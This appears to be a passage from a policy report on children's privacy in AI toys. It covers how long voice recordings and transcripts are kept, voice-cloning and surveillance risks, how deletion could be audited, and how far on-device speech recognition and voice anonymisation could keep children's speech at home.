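The 104,000 includes all current users and the roughly 4,000 who left in the past month. The 1,400 is based on children playing evenly around the clock, so the true number would be several times higher after school and close to zero at night. The last row is based on one parent in ten saving a clip and nobody ever deleting one. Even saved clips therefore need an expiry date, unless the company sends them to the parent's phone and keeps no copy.

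A 30-day limit keeps the recordings of about 246,000 former users from the thief. The protection against cloning is more limited, because only about 100,000 former users left in the last two years, and older recordings would make outdated clones. Conversations can be used to embarrass or pressure people for longer, and a family's names and relationships mostly stay the same.

Counting children also understates how much the limit reduces the risk of surveillance. Over five years the company would record about 61 million hours of speech, but under the 30-day rule it would hold only one million at any one time. That leaves less for employees to hear or a thief to steal. The US Department of Justice alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it.

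All these figures apply to an intruder who copies the files once. An intruder who stays for a week could capture nearly every active child's voice, even if the company deletes each recording within seconds.

### What remains after the audio is gone

Transcripts are the most obvious data that can remain after recordings are deleted. Bondu deleted its recordings on a schedule but still exposed about 50,000 chat logs. According to the Justice Department's complaint against Amazon, selecting "delete recording" for Alexa removed both the play button and the text from the screen, but until mid-2019 Amazon kept the transcript and used it to improve its products. Parents therefore had reason to think they had deleted the transcript too.

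Deleting the child's half of the conversation may not be enough either. 700WLW reports that NBC News could follow conversations using only the toy replies that Miko had left exposed. A deadline for deleting transcripts should therefore cover the toy's replies, whether the company stores them as text or audio.

A speaker embedding can preserve some of the cloning risk after the recording is deleted. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that software can turn embeddings back into speech that a voice-recognition system accepts as the same person. A company that wants to remove the voice therefore has to delete the embedding too.

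Companies usually keep a child's profile longer than anything else from a conversation. Miko says its robot may ask for a user's age and preferences or infer them from what the user says. The company keeps the child's profile and record of play for as long as the account exists. A stranger may learn more from a one-line summary such as "afraid of the dark, lives with her grandmother" than from an hour of audio.

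Backups delay deletion. Miko allows itself 45 days to act on a parent's deletion request and gives 90 days as an example of how often it overwrites its backups. If both take the full time, the data could survive for about four and a half months after the parent asked. The backups are encrypted, and Miko says staff can't use them for ordinary business. Audio kept for only a few seconds will probably be gone before any backup runs.

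### Copies at the suppliers

A toy company's deletion deadline binds the firms that process the speech only if its contracts with them include it. Miko says it tells its suppliers to delete a child's data when it deletes its own copy, but it doesn't say whether it checks that they have.

How long a supplier keeps the data can depend on which of its services the toy uses. OpenAI retains nothing from requests to its standard transcription service. For live spoken conversations with a model, it keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and these may include what the user and the model said. If a customer creates a custom voice, OpenAI stores it until the customer deletes it. Customers can get "zero data retention" on many of these services if OpenAI approves their application. A toy maker that switched from separate transcription to live speech, perhaps to make the toy answer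 faster, could therefore lengthen retention from nothing to up to 30 days, even if its promise about its own servers stayed the same.

A court can also override a deletion deadline. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted evidence for a copyright case unrelated to toys. But according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered business customers who build products on its models, so it would have applied to a toy maker using the ordinary service.

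OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, it still held some data from April to September under restricted access. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. This is a good reason not to keep a recording, even briefly, if nobody needs it.

### Models trained on the recordings

A model trained on children's voices can outlast the recordings by years. The Alexa order expressly leaves Amazon free to keep using any model it made before deleting the recordings.

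How much this matters depends on the model. Speech-recognition software produces text, so a thief couldn't simply use a stolen copy to imitate a child's voice. A speech generator is riskier. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearing the Whispers* that generators adapted to a set of recordings imitate the people in that set more closely than they imitate others, so the model retains some information about those voices.

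Researchers have begun looking for ways to remove one person's voice from a cloning model without discarding the model. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes retraining the model so that it responds to a clip of that person in a different voice but still copies everyone else. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) describes suppressing the features of that person's voice each time the model runs, without retraining it.

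Both methods could help a cloning service refuse certain voices. They help a toy's owner less, because a criminal with a stolen clip can use a different model. The company would also presumably need to keep a sample or measurement of the child's voice to know which voice to suppress, even though the parent wanted that data deleted.

### Can anyone check that a company has deleted the data?

Parents can't tell whether a company has deleted their child's recordings, because an empty list in the app shows only that the app has stopped displaying them. Even the company may not know. According to the Justice Department's complaint, Amazon found in February 2018 that it was failing to delete some users' location data, marked the problem as corrected that October, and discovered the following April that it wasn't. Amazon took corrective action in September 2019, then found further errors on five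 occasions up to early 2022. The data was in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach. Amazon denied breaking the law, but a large company could plausibly lose track of its copies this way, and so could a small one that rents its servers and speech software.

An auditor could check whether a company deletes recordings by testing the deletion instead of reading the policy. The auditor could open a family account, say some unusual phrases to the toy, ask for deletion, and then search the company's databases, logs and backups for those phrases. Suppliers would also have to take part. Existing certifications may not include such a test. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators asked Miko what testing kidSAFE had done on its devices before certifying them, which suggests that they couldn't tell from the certificate.

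The Alexa order relies largely on Amazon to report its own compliance. For ten years, a vice president must certify compliance annually, and Amazon must keep records of deletion requests. Having to sign the certificate gives the executive a reason to question engineers closely. The order also lets FTC investigators pose as customers and demand documents, so they could carry out a test like the one above.

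Outsiders can sometimes test whether a speech generator was trained on a person's voice, without the company's help or access to the model's inner workings. Cai and colleagues gave a generator a few clips of a person, asked it to speak in that voice, and measured how closely the result matched. Given one person whose recordings had trained the model and one whose hadn't, the test would correctly tell which was which at least 80% of the time, and nearly always in the best cases. But the study used standard collections of speech, not children's, and a parent would need separate recordings of the child to run the test. A positive result would suggest that the company had trained on the child's voice at some point, but it couldn't show whether the company still had the files.

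It is harder to tell which recordings were used to train models that take in sound and respond in text, which are closer to what an AI toy uses to understand a child. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tried to do this for two such models. On one well-known collection, their test scored 0.94 for one of the models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a simple program that never used the model scored 0.998, using only differences in sound between the training recordings and the others. On a speech collection without those differences, the test's score fell to between 0.51 and 0.52.

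Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models memorise few individual recordings, which is good for the children. But it makes a regulator's job harder, because a company that had secretly trained on children's speech would get the same result as one that hadn't. Cai and colleagues largely avoided the problem by drawing both groups at random from the same collection, but an investigator dealing with a real company can't do that.

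New York's new chatbot law allows orders to destroy a model. Such an order removes the need to prove that the model retains nothing from a person's recordings. Someone would still have to check for spare copies, and the company would also lose what the model had lawfully learned from other people's speech. That loss seems a fair deterrent for a company that knowingly ignored parents' refusals, but it would be a harsh penalty for a mistake that affected a dozen families.

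### The reasons for keeping audio

According to the complaint, Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review the recordings, and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that none of these purposes requires keeping a recording forever. This is a convincing argument against indefinite retention, but it doesn't settle whether a company could reasonably keep recordings for 30 days.

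Parental access is a weak reason for keeping audio by default. Amazon argued that stored recordings give parents insight into how their children use Alexa, and that parents could delete them or choose to save none. A transcript gives most of the same insight. Some parents want the audio so they can hear their three-year-old's pronunciation again years later, but a save button would let them keep those recordings without archiving everything else.

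Safety review is a better reason to keep records of conversations, though mostly as text. If a toy tells a child where to find matches, the dangerous answer is in the transcript. Curio keeps only transcripts for its safety checks. Audio helps explain a strange reply when the software misheard the child. A company could keep the few recordings from around a flagged exchange for about a week and delete the rest immediately.

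Companies and families may both need records for legal claims. Miko keeps proof of a parent's consent for eight years after an account closes, which it can do without keeping the child's voice. Deleting every transcript after a day would protect customers from thieves, but it would also protect the company from lawsuits, because a family could struggle to prove what a toy said. Letting parents download conversations, and pausing deletion for an account when a parent complains, would solve most of this problem.

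### Could volunteers' recordings replace customers'?

The strongest reason to keep audio is to improve recognition of children's speech, but the Fraunhofer study suggests that a company may not need its customers' recordings for this. In the study, 9.5 hours of real recordings from 116 children, about five minutes per child, more than halved the recogniser's errors on children's stories. The company in the example above records more than 33,000 hours a day.

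Those recordings hardly helped the software recognize children talking about science. Training it on a much larger set, 168 hours from 567 pupils talking to the science tutor, cut errors on that kind of speech from 22.2% to 14.6%, but on the stories only from 19.8% to 17.7%. When Goodarzi and colleagues trained it on both sets and cloned speech, it did well on both kinds of speech, with error rates of 8.5% and 14.8%. The training recordings evidently must resemble the speech the software will be used to recognize, which is the best argument for training it on what customers say to the toy.

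A toy company could get similar recordings by paying a few hundred families to let their children play with the toy for a study. It could recruit three-year-olds, children with strong accents and children who stammer, whom a general collection may lack. The parents would know what the company was recording and when it would delete the files. People would have to listen to the recordings to transcribe them accurately, and it's better that they hear children whose parents agreed to that.

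A collection of recordings from a few hundred volunteers would still be worth stealing, and it would miss some of the unusual things that 100,000 children say. But the company could learn new words and topics from text without keeping the audio. If someone stole the collection, the thief would have only the volunteers' recordings, and the company could identify and warn their parents.

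## How much speech processing can be done on the toy itself?

A bare computer the size of a credit card can turn an older child's speech into text about as accurately as a large general-purpose model, without sending audio out of the house. It can also write and speak the toy's replies, but the small language models it can run get many facts wrong. The hardware would also drain a toy's battery within a few hours. No company seems to sell an AI toy that handles whole conversations offline.

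### Four designs

A toy maker can leave all the processing to the cloud, as Curio does. Curio says on its website that without Wi-Fi its toys would "just be a regular plush". The toy can instead do its own speech recognition and send out only the text. It can also send out sound after voice anonymisation, which alters a recording so that the words can still be understood but nobody can recognise the speaker. Finally, everything can stay local, inside the toy or on a phone or computer in the house.

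| Design | What a breach of the company's servers could reveal |
|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | Any raw audio not yet deleted, transcripts, the toy's replies and the child's profile |
| Speech recognition on the toy | Transcripts, replies and profile, but no recording of the child |
| Anonymised audio sent out | The child's words in an altered voice, along with transcripts, replies and profile |
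| Everything local | Account details, and anything that the parents' app backs up online |

If the toy converts speech to text itself, it doesn't have to send recordings to the server, so even an intruder who stays on the server for weeks can't collect the child's voice. Prompt deletion doesn't give this protection, because the intruder can copy new recordings as they arrive. On-toy speech recognition would not have protected the 50,000 chat logs at Bondu, which were already text. CloudPets couldn't have used it because its toys sent voice messages, which require the recording itself.

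### Speech recognition on a Raspberry Pi

The best evidence for speech recognition on the toy comes from *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen, July 2025). The researchers further trained small versions of the recogniser Whisper on the MyST recordings of pupils talking to a science tutor. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values it learns in training. They then timed the adapted models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

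| Whisper version | Parameters | Word error rate before adaptation | After adaptation | Time to transcribe a 9-second clip on the Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 28.0% | 15.9% | 3.5 seconds |
| Base | 74 million | 22.9% | 13.9% | 5.5 seconds |
| Small | 244 million | 18.8% | 13.0% | 17 seconds |
| Large | 1,550 million | 17.6% | Not given | Not tested |

The adapted tiny model made fewer errors than the unadapted large one, which is 40 times its size. For this kind of speech, then, training on children's voices matters more than model size. Compressing the tiny model cut processing time on a graphics processor by about a fifth but raised the error rate to 19.3%. On the Pi, the compressed model was sometimes no faster.

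The tiny model used at most 15% of the Pi's memory and the small one at most 17%, so memory was not a problem. Heat was more of a problem, because the small model pushed the processor close to 80°C, at which point the Pi slowed down to cool off. Dutta and colleagues concluded that this model might not suit the board. A processor inside a stuffed toy would presumably get even hotter.

The team calculated the error rates from 28 hours of test speech, but on a powerful graphics processor rather than the Pi. The trials on the Pi used three clips. The researchers played these through a loudspeaker in a sound booth to test the effect of a cheap microphone, and one came out noticeably worse. They measured speed on the original files, not on these re-recordings. These tests don't establish how well the system would work in a bedroom with the television on. Dutta and colleagues also give a lower error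 rate of 11.8%, but only after discarding utterances of one or two words and those that a large Whisper model got mostly wrong. A toy can't discard these utterances, and very short ones such as "no" and "why?" are common in children's speech.

At least one supplier already sells software for processing speech on the toy. Sensory's *AI That Listens, Sees, and Understands* advertises speech recognition that is tuned to children's voices, comes in several sizes and can run on the device. An advertisement is better evidence that toy makers can buy the software than that it works well.

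### Under-fives and other languages

The pupils in MyST were about 8 to 11, but many AI toys are for three-year-olds. The closest work on small devices is *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training* (Arboleda, Hjelmeset and colleagues, August 2026). It describes a model that runs on an Android phone and recognises phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The model has 94 million parameters and takes up 360 MB.

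The team's main finding was that the model's error rate fell from 65% to 31% when they trained it to predict the speaker's age group as well as the sounds. The age predictions themselves were useless, since the model almost always picked the most common group. The team suspects that the extra task kept the model from fitting too closely to that group's voices, but hasn't shown this.

The error rate was 32% for ages 3 to 4 and 29% for ages 8 to 11, so the youngest children's speech was only slightly harder to recognise. These rates measure errors in the symbols for individual sounds, not in whole words. The app compares a child's pronunciation with a known sentence, which is much easier than recognising a three-year-old's unscripted speech.

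Larger systems can transcribe some preschool speech. According to the review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), older software got 57.8% of words wrong for children aged 3 to 5 in classrooms, while a newer method built on Whisper got 18% wrong in another set of preschool recordings. Toddlers' speech is harder to recognize. A model adapted in stages to younger and younger speakers still got 60% of speech sounds wrong for two children recorded at home between the ages of one and four. Nobody seems to have published word error rates for under-fives on hardware that would fit in a toy.

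The English results don't hold for every language either. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested unadapted Whisper models on Arabic-speaking children. The word error rate was 415% for the tiny model and 66% for the best large model. The rate can exceed 100% because words the model invents also count as errors. Adaptation might help a lot, as it did in English, but it would first require recordings of enough Arabic-speaking children. A company that sells one toy in twenty countries would be tempted to do recognition locally in English and use the cloud for the other languages.

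### Masking names before upload

A toy could also mask the most sensitive words and let a large cloud model transcribe the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) describes a system that does this in under 100 MB. A tiny Whisper model makes a rough transcript and timestamps each word. A second, much smaller model marks the names, places, dates and times, and the device covers those words with white noise before uploading the recording. When the cloud's transcript comes back, the device fills the gaps from its rough transcript.

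The tiny model's rough transcript can be badly wrong and still show when the sensitive words occur, so they can be covered. In one example, the model turned a sentence about a wife's birthday party into one about an apartment, but still timed the sensitive words correctly. Covering them with noise worked better than silence, because the cloud model tended to stop at a silent gap or make something up.

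The system kept about 83% of the sensitive items from the cloud, partly because it didn't upload every recording. When the tiny model's confidence in its own transcript was high enough, which happened 39% of the time, the whole recording stayed on the device. When the system uploaded every recording, it hid 72% of the sensitive items. The share hidden also fell by about ten percentage points when the tests included recordings from across a room, where a toy often is.

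For a toy, this method is a partial solution at best. It was tested on commands to a voice assistant, such as questions about a four o'clock meeting, and not on children's chatter. It missed about one sensitive item in six. A child can also say something very private without mentioning a name or a date. The method doesn't change the voice either, so the upload would still work as a reference clip for cloning. Benazir and Lin acknowledge this limit and suggest adding anonymisation if the voice also needs protection.

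### Disguising the child's voice

Most anonymisation software was trained on adult speech, and it tends to make children sound like adults or garble their words. In June 2026, Tushar, Miao and Tong adapted a system to children in *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization in Single and Multi-Speaker Speech*. It separates a recording into the words, the rise and fall of the pitch, and a speaker embedding, which is a numerical representation of the child's voice. It then replaces the embedding with one from a pool of 16 synthetic childlike voices and rebuilds the speech, which should sound like a different child.

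The team measured privacy by using voice-matching software to compare original recordings with anonymised ones. A higher equal error rate means the voices are harder to link, and at 50% the software does no better than chance. They measured usefulness by running a large Whisper speech-recognition model on the anonymised speech.

| Recordings | Ages | Equal error rate, before and after | Word error rate, before and after |
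|---|---|---|---|
| MyST, American English | 8–11 | 15.39% → 45.09% | 14.55% → 16.64% |
| MPS, Indian-accented English | 7–11 | 0.01% → 40.94% | 12.68% → 15.72% |
| SpeechOcean, Mandarin-accented English | 6–10 | 4.32% → 39.88% | 27.26% → 43.36% |
| SpeechOcean, Mandarin-accented English | 11–15 | 2.24% → 38.46% | 12.03% → 23.61% |

In a house where four people are equally likely to have spoken, a match with one of them would be right about 65% of the time at the original MyST error rate. After anonymisation, it would be right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess. Anonymisation also led to about two more wrong words in every hundred.

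The other collections did worse on both counts. Anonymised voices were somewhat easier to link, and for the younger Mandarin-accented children the recogniser went from missing about a quarter of the words to missing more than 40%. The system had practised on MyST, so MyST is the flattering case. (Anonymisation did change more in the Indian-accented recordings, where the matching software had been almost perfect beforehand.)

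The privacy figures may not hold against a stronger attacker. The matching software in this test was trained on adult voices and was already wrong 15% of the time on unaltered MyST recordings. Tushar and colleagues call for tests with stronger attackers. One such attacker could run the same anonymiser on many children's recordings and train a matcher on the results. This would probably bring the error rate below 45%, particularly since the anonymiser does not change the child's pitch pattern.

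Siblings also make speech harder to recognise. When two people speak, the software first has to isolate the child's voice, and it needs a sample of that voice to do so. With two children talking, the recogniser got 54% to 82% of the words wrong, compared with 14% to 22% for two adults. It got 62% wrong even when the children didn't talk over each other.

If a toy can transcribe speech itself, it may not need to send out sound at all. On MyST, a large model transcribing anonymised speech got 16.64% of the words wrong, while the adapted tiny model on a Raspberry Pi got 15.9% wrong without needing to upload anything. The two studies prepared their test recordings differently, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that anonymisation gains little for a toy that only needs text. It makes more sense for recordings that a person has to hear, such as a sample that engineers check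 for recognition mistakes. Tushar and colleagues also report no trial on a small device, and a company that anonymised the sound on its own server would still receive the real voice.

### Running the whole conversation at home

A toy that needs no server also has to write its replies and speak them. Naeem, Ruma and colleagues (2026), in *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)*, ran all of this on a Raspberry Pi 5. The device began to answer 3.2 seconds after the speaker stopped, and the language model took 1.8 of those seconds. It got 4.1% of words wrong in a quiet room and 14.2% in a noisy one. The test speech was short commands from ten bilingual speakers, apparently adults, so for children's toys the delay is more informative than the accuracy.

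The team chose a language model called TinyLlama because it was quick and took little memory, but it performed poorly in another study. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLlama and 24 other models for use in educational robots. TinyLlama scored 21.4% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, and came last for the quality of its teaching.

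Better models exist at this size. Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 57.2% on the knowledge test, compared with about 89% for human experts, and on a Pi 5 it produced text faster than a toy would speak it. Gemma3, with 1 billion parameters, got the highest teaching score of all, 8.5 out of ten, but scored 24.0% for knowledge. Five human raters also preferred it to the other three models they checked. Gemma3's results are more worrying for a toy because a child cannot tell a clear explanation from a correct one.

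Lamouille and colleagues had university students in mind, and one of their ten teaching questions was about how to write a master's thesis. They didn't test how the models answer a six-year-old who asks about matches. Some toys that use far larger models have answered such questions badly, and there is no reason to expect small models to be safer.

These models are improving quickly, though. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), published in November, a team at Alibaba describes a 173 MB language model. It scored 43.4% on a revised version of the knowledge test and, on average across 11 tests, beat a model twice its size. The team also used it to build a voice assistant that runs entirely on a mobile device and stops talking when the user interrupts. But new phones and tablets have far better processors than plush toys do.

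### Chips and batteries

*An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) lists retail prices of $55 for a Raspberry Pi 4, $80 for a Pi 5 and $130 for the faster Orange Pi 5 Pro. A manufacturer would pay less in bulk and could use a chip without the parts a toy doesn't need. Even so, this hardware could easily cost more than the cheapest AI toys sell for, though it would be affordable in a robot costing several hundred dollars.

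The battery may be the bigger obstacle. Naeem and colleagues measured 9 watts while the language model was running and 4.2 watts when the device was idle. At those rates, a 10 watt-hour battery, about what a small phone has, would last just over an hour in constant conversation and less than two and a half hours idle. Speech recognition itself uses little energy. Benazir and Lin's system used about 39 joules to process a six-second clip, so the same battery could process some 900 clips if the computer used nothing in between. A practical toy would therefore sleep until the child pressed a button, which is also the most private trigger.

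Better software helps too. Nguyen and Nguyen found that switching the program that runs the language model on the Orange Pi made the model three to four times as fast and cut power use by 30% to 40%.

A toy can also leave most of the speech processing to a device the family already owns. The prototype in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) is a small wearable that records a question and sends it over Wi-Fi to the wearer's phone, which does the rest of the processing. On an iPhone, the language model ran only while the app was open on the screen. If a toy worked the same way, a parent would have to leave the iPhone near it and couldn't use the phone for anything else while the child played.

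Speech processing can also run on a home computer. OpenToys (2026), a free project for hobbyists, puts a cheap Wi-Fi chip in the toy and runs the speech recognition, language model and voice on a Mac in the same house. It is the closest families can get to a fully local AI toy, but they have to build it themselves. It also includes voice cloning, intended for giving the toy the voice of a parent or favourite character, which needs less than ten seconds of audio. The design can therefore put cloning software on the family computer even while it keeps a child's recordings away from strangers.

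### What stays unsolved

A toy that sends only text removes most of the cloning risk but very little of the surveillance risk, so the rules on deleting transcripts matter as much as they do for a toy that sends audio.

Keeping everything local means the recordings are stored in the toy. Children leave toys on buses, and parents sell them or give them away. Whoever ends up with the toy might be able to copy its memory, unless the maker has encrypted it and stored the key where opening the case won't reveal it. Local storage is still a large improvement on a central archive, because a stolen toy exposes one family instead of hundreds of thousands. But it doesn't protect a child from a violent parent who wants to know what she has been saying and already has the toy.

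Local processing also doesn't stop someone from listening through an unsecured microphone. Doing speech recognition on the doll would not have made My Friend Cayla any harder to eavesdrop on, because an eavesdropper could connect over Bluetooth and take the sound directly. A toy that passes audio to a phone or a Mac has another such connection to secure.

Software updates are the hardest problem. A company can sell a toy that keeps speech at home, then change that a year later with an update the family never notices. The reason might be ordinary, such as complaints that the toy misunderstands three-year-olds. An intruder who controlled the update system could make the same change to every toy at once. Updates can't simply be forbidden, because the maker needs them to fix security flaws and bad answers, and EU law will require security updates. Even the phoneme app from August 2026, which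 works offline, first downloads its model from a remote server.

A company that can't see conversations can't notice that its toy has started giving dangerous advice. Parents would have to report it, or the toy would have to warn them. This is a fair reason to let a parent send the company a single flagged exchange, but not a good reason to send it every conversation.

### What a rule would have to specify and test

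"On-device processing" is too vague for a rule, since a manufacturer could use the phrase for a toy that recognises its wake word locally and uploads everything after it. A useful rule would list what may not leave the home: raw audio, anonymised audio, speaker embeddings and, in the strictest version, transcripts. It would also define whether the home includes a parent's phone, which may back up its contents to the cloud.

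The rule would also have to cover exceptions. Benazir and Lin's system sensibly uploads a recording when its own transcript looks doubtful. In a toy, though, those recordings would come disproportionately from the youngest children and those with a stammer or a strong accent, so these children would lose the protection most often. The rule could instead require the toy to ask the child to repeat herself.

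Testing whether a toy processes speech offline is easier than testing whether a company has deleted its recordings, because the tester can watch the toy's connection and doesn't need access to the company's servers. Naeem and colleagues propose measuring the data the toy sends and receives, which should be zero for an offline device. This is a good measure, but only if the toy has a working internet connection during the test, since any toy would pass with the Wi-Fi off.

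Testers can also count bytes to check that a toy allowed to send text isn't sending audio, even when the traffic is encrypted. Twenty minutes of a child's speech is about 2,000 words, or 12 kilobytes of text. The same speech as compressed audio takes around 2,400 kilobytes. Encryption and connection overhead would obscure the exact sizes but couldn't hide a 200-fold difference. However, a single four-second clip is only about 8 kilobytes, so an occasional upload could go unnoticed. To catch those, testers would need the maker to give them a toy whose traffic they can decrypt.

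A test before launch doesn't cover later software updates, so the tester would need to repeat it after every update that affects the microphone or the network connection. The toy should install only updates that the maker has digitally signed. If an update would make the toy send out a new kind of data, it should require the parent's consent first, and the toy should keep working if the parent declines. A physical switch that cuts power to the microphone lets the family stop the toy from recording, whatever software it runs.

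Anonymisation needs a more detailed standard, because "anonymised" can mean almost anything. The rule would have to set a minimum equal error rate, measured with a matcher trained on children's voices and on the output of the same anonymiser. It should require results for each age group and language the toy is sold for. Otherwise, a maker could quote an equal error rate of 45% measured on American ten-year-olds for a toy used by four-year-olds in Shanghai.

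Shops could ask for such tests before a law requires them. Amazon now approves brands before they can sell AI toys, and Giella quotes Rachel Franz of Fairplay as insisting that people who understand child development help design the process. Those people could judge what a toy says, but someone else would have to monitor it for a week to measure the data it sends.
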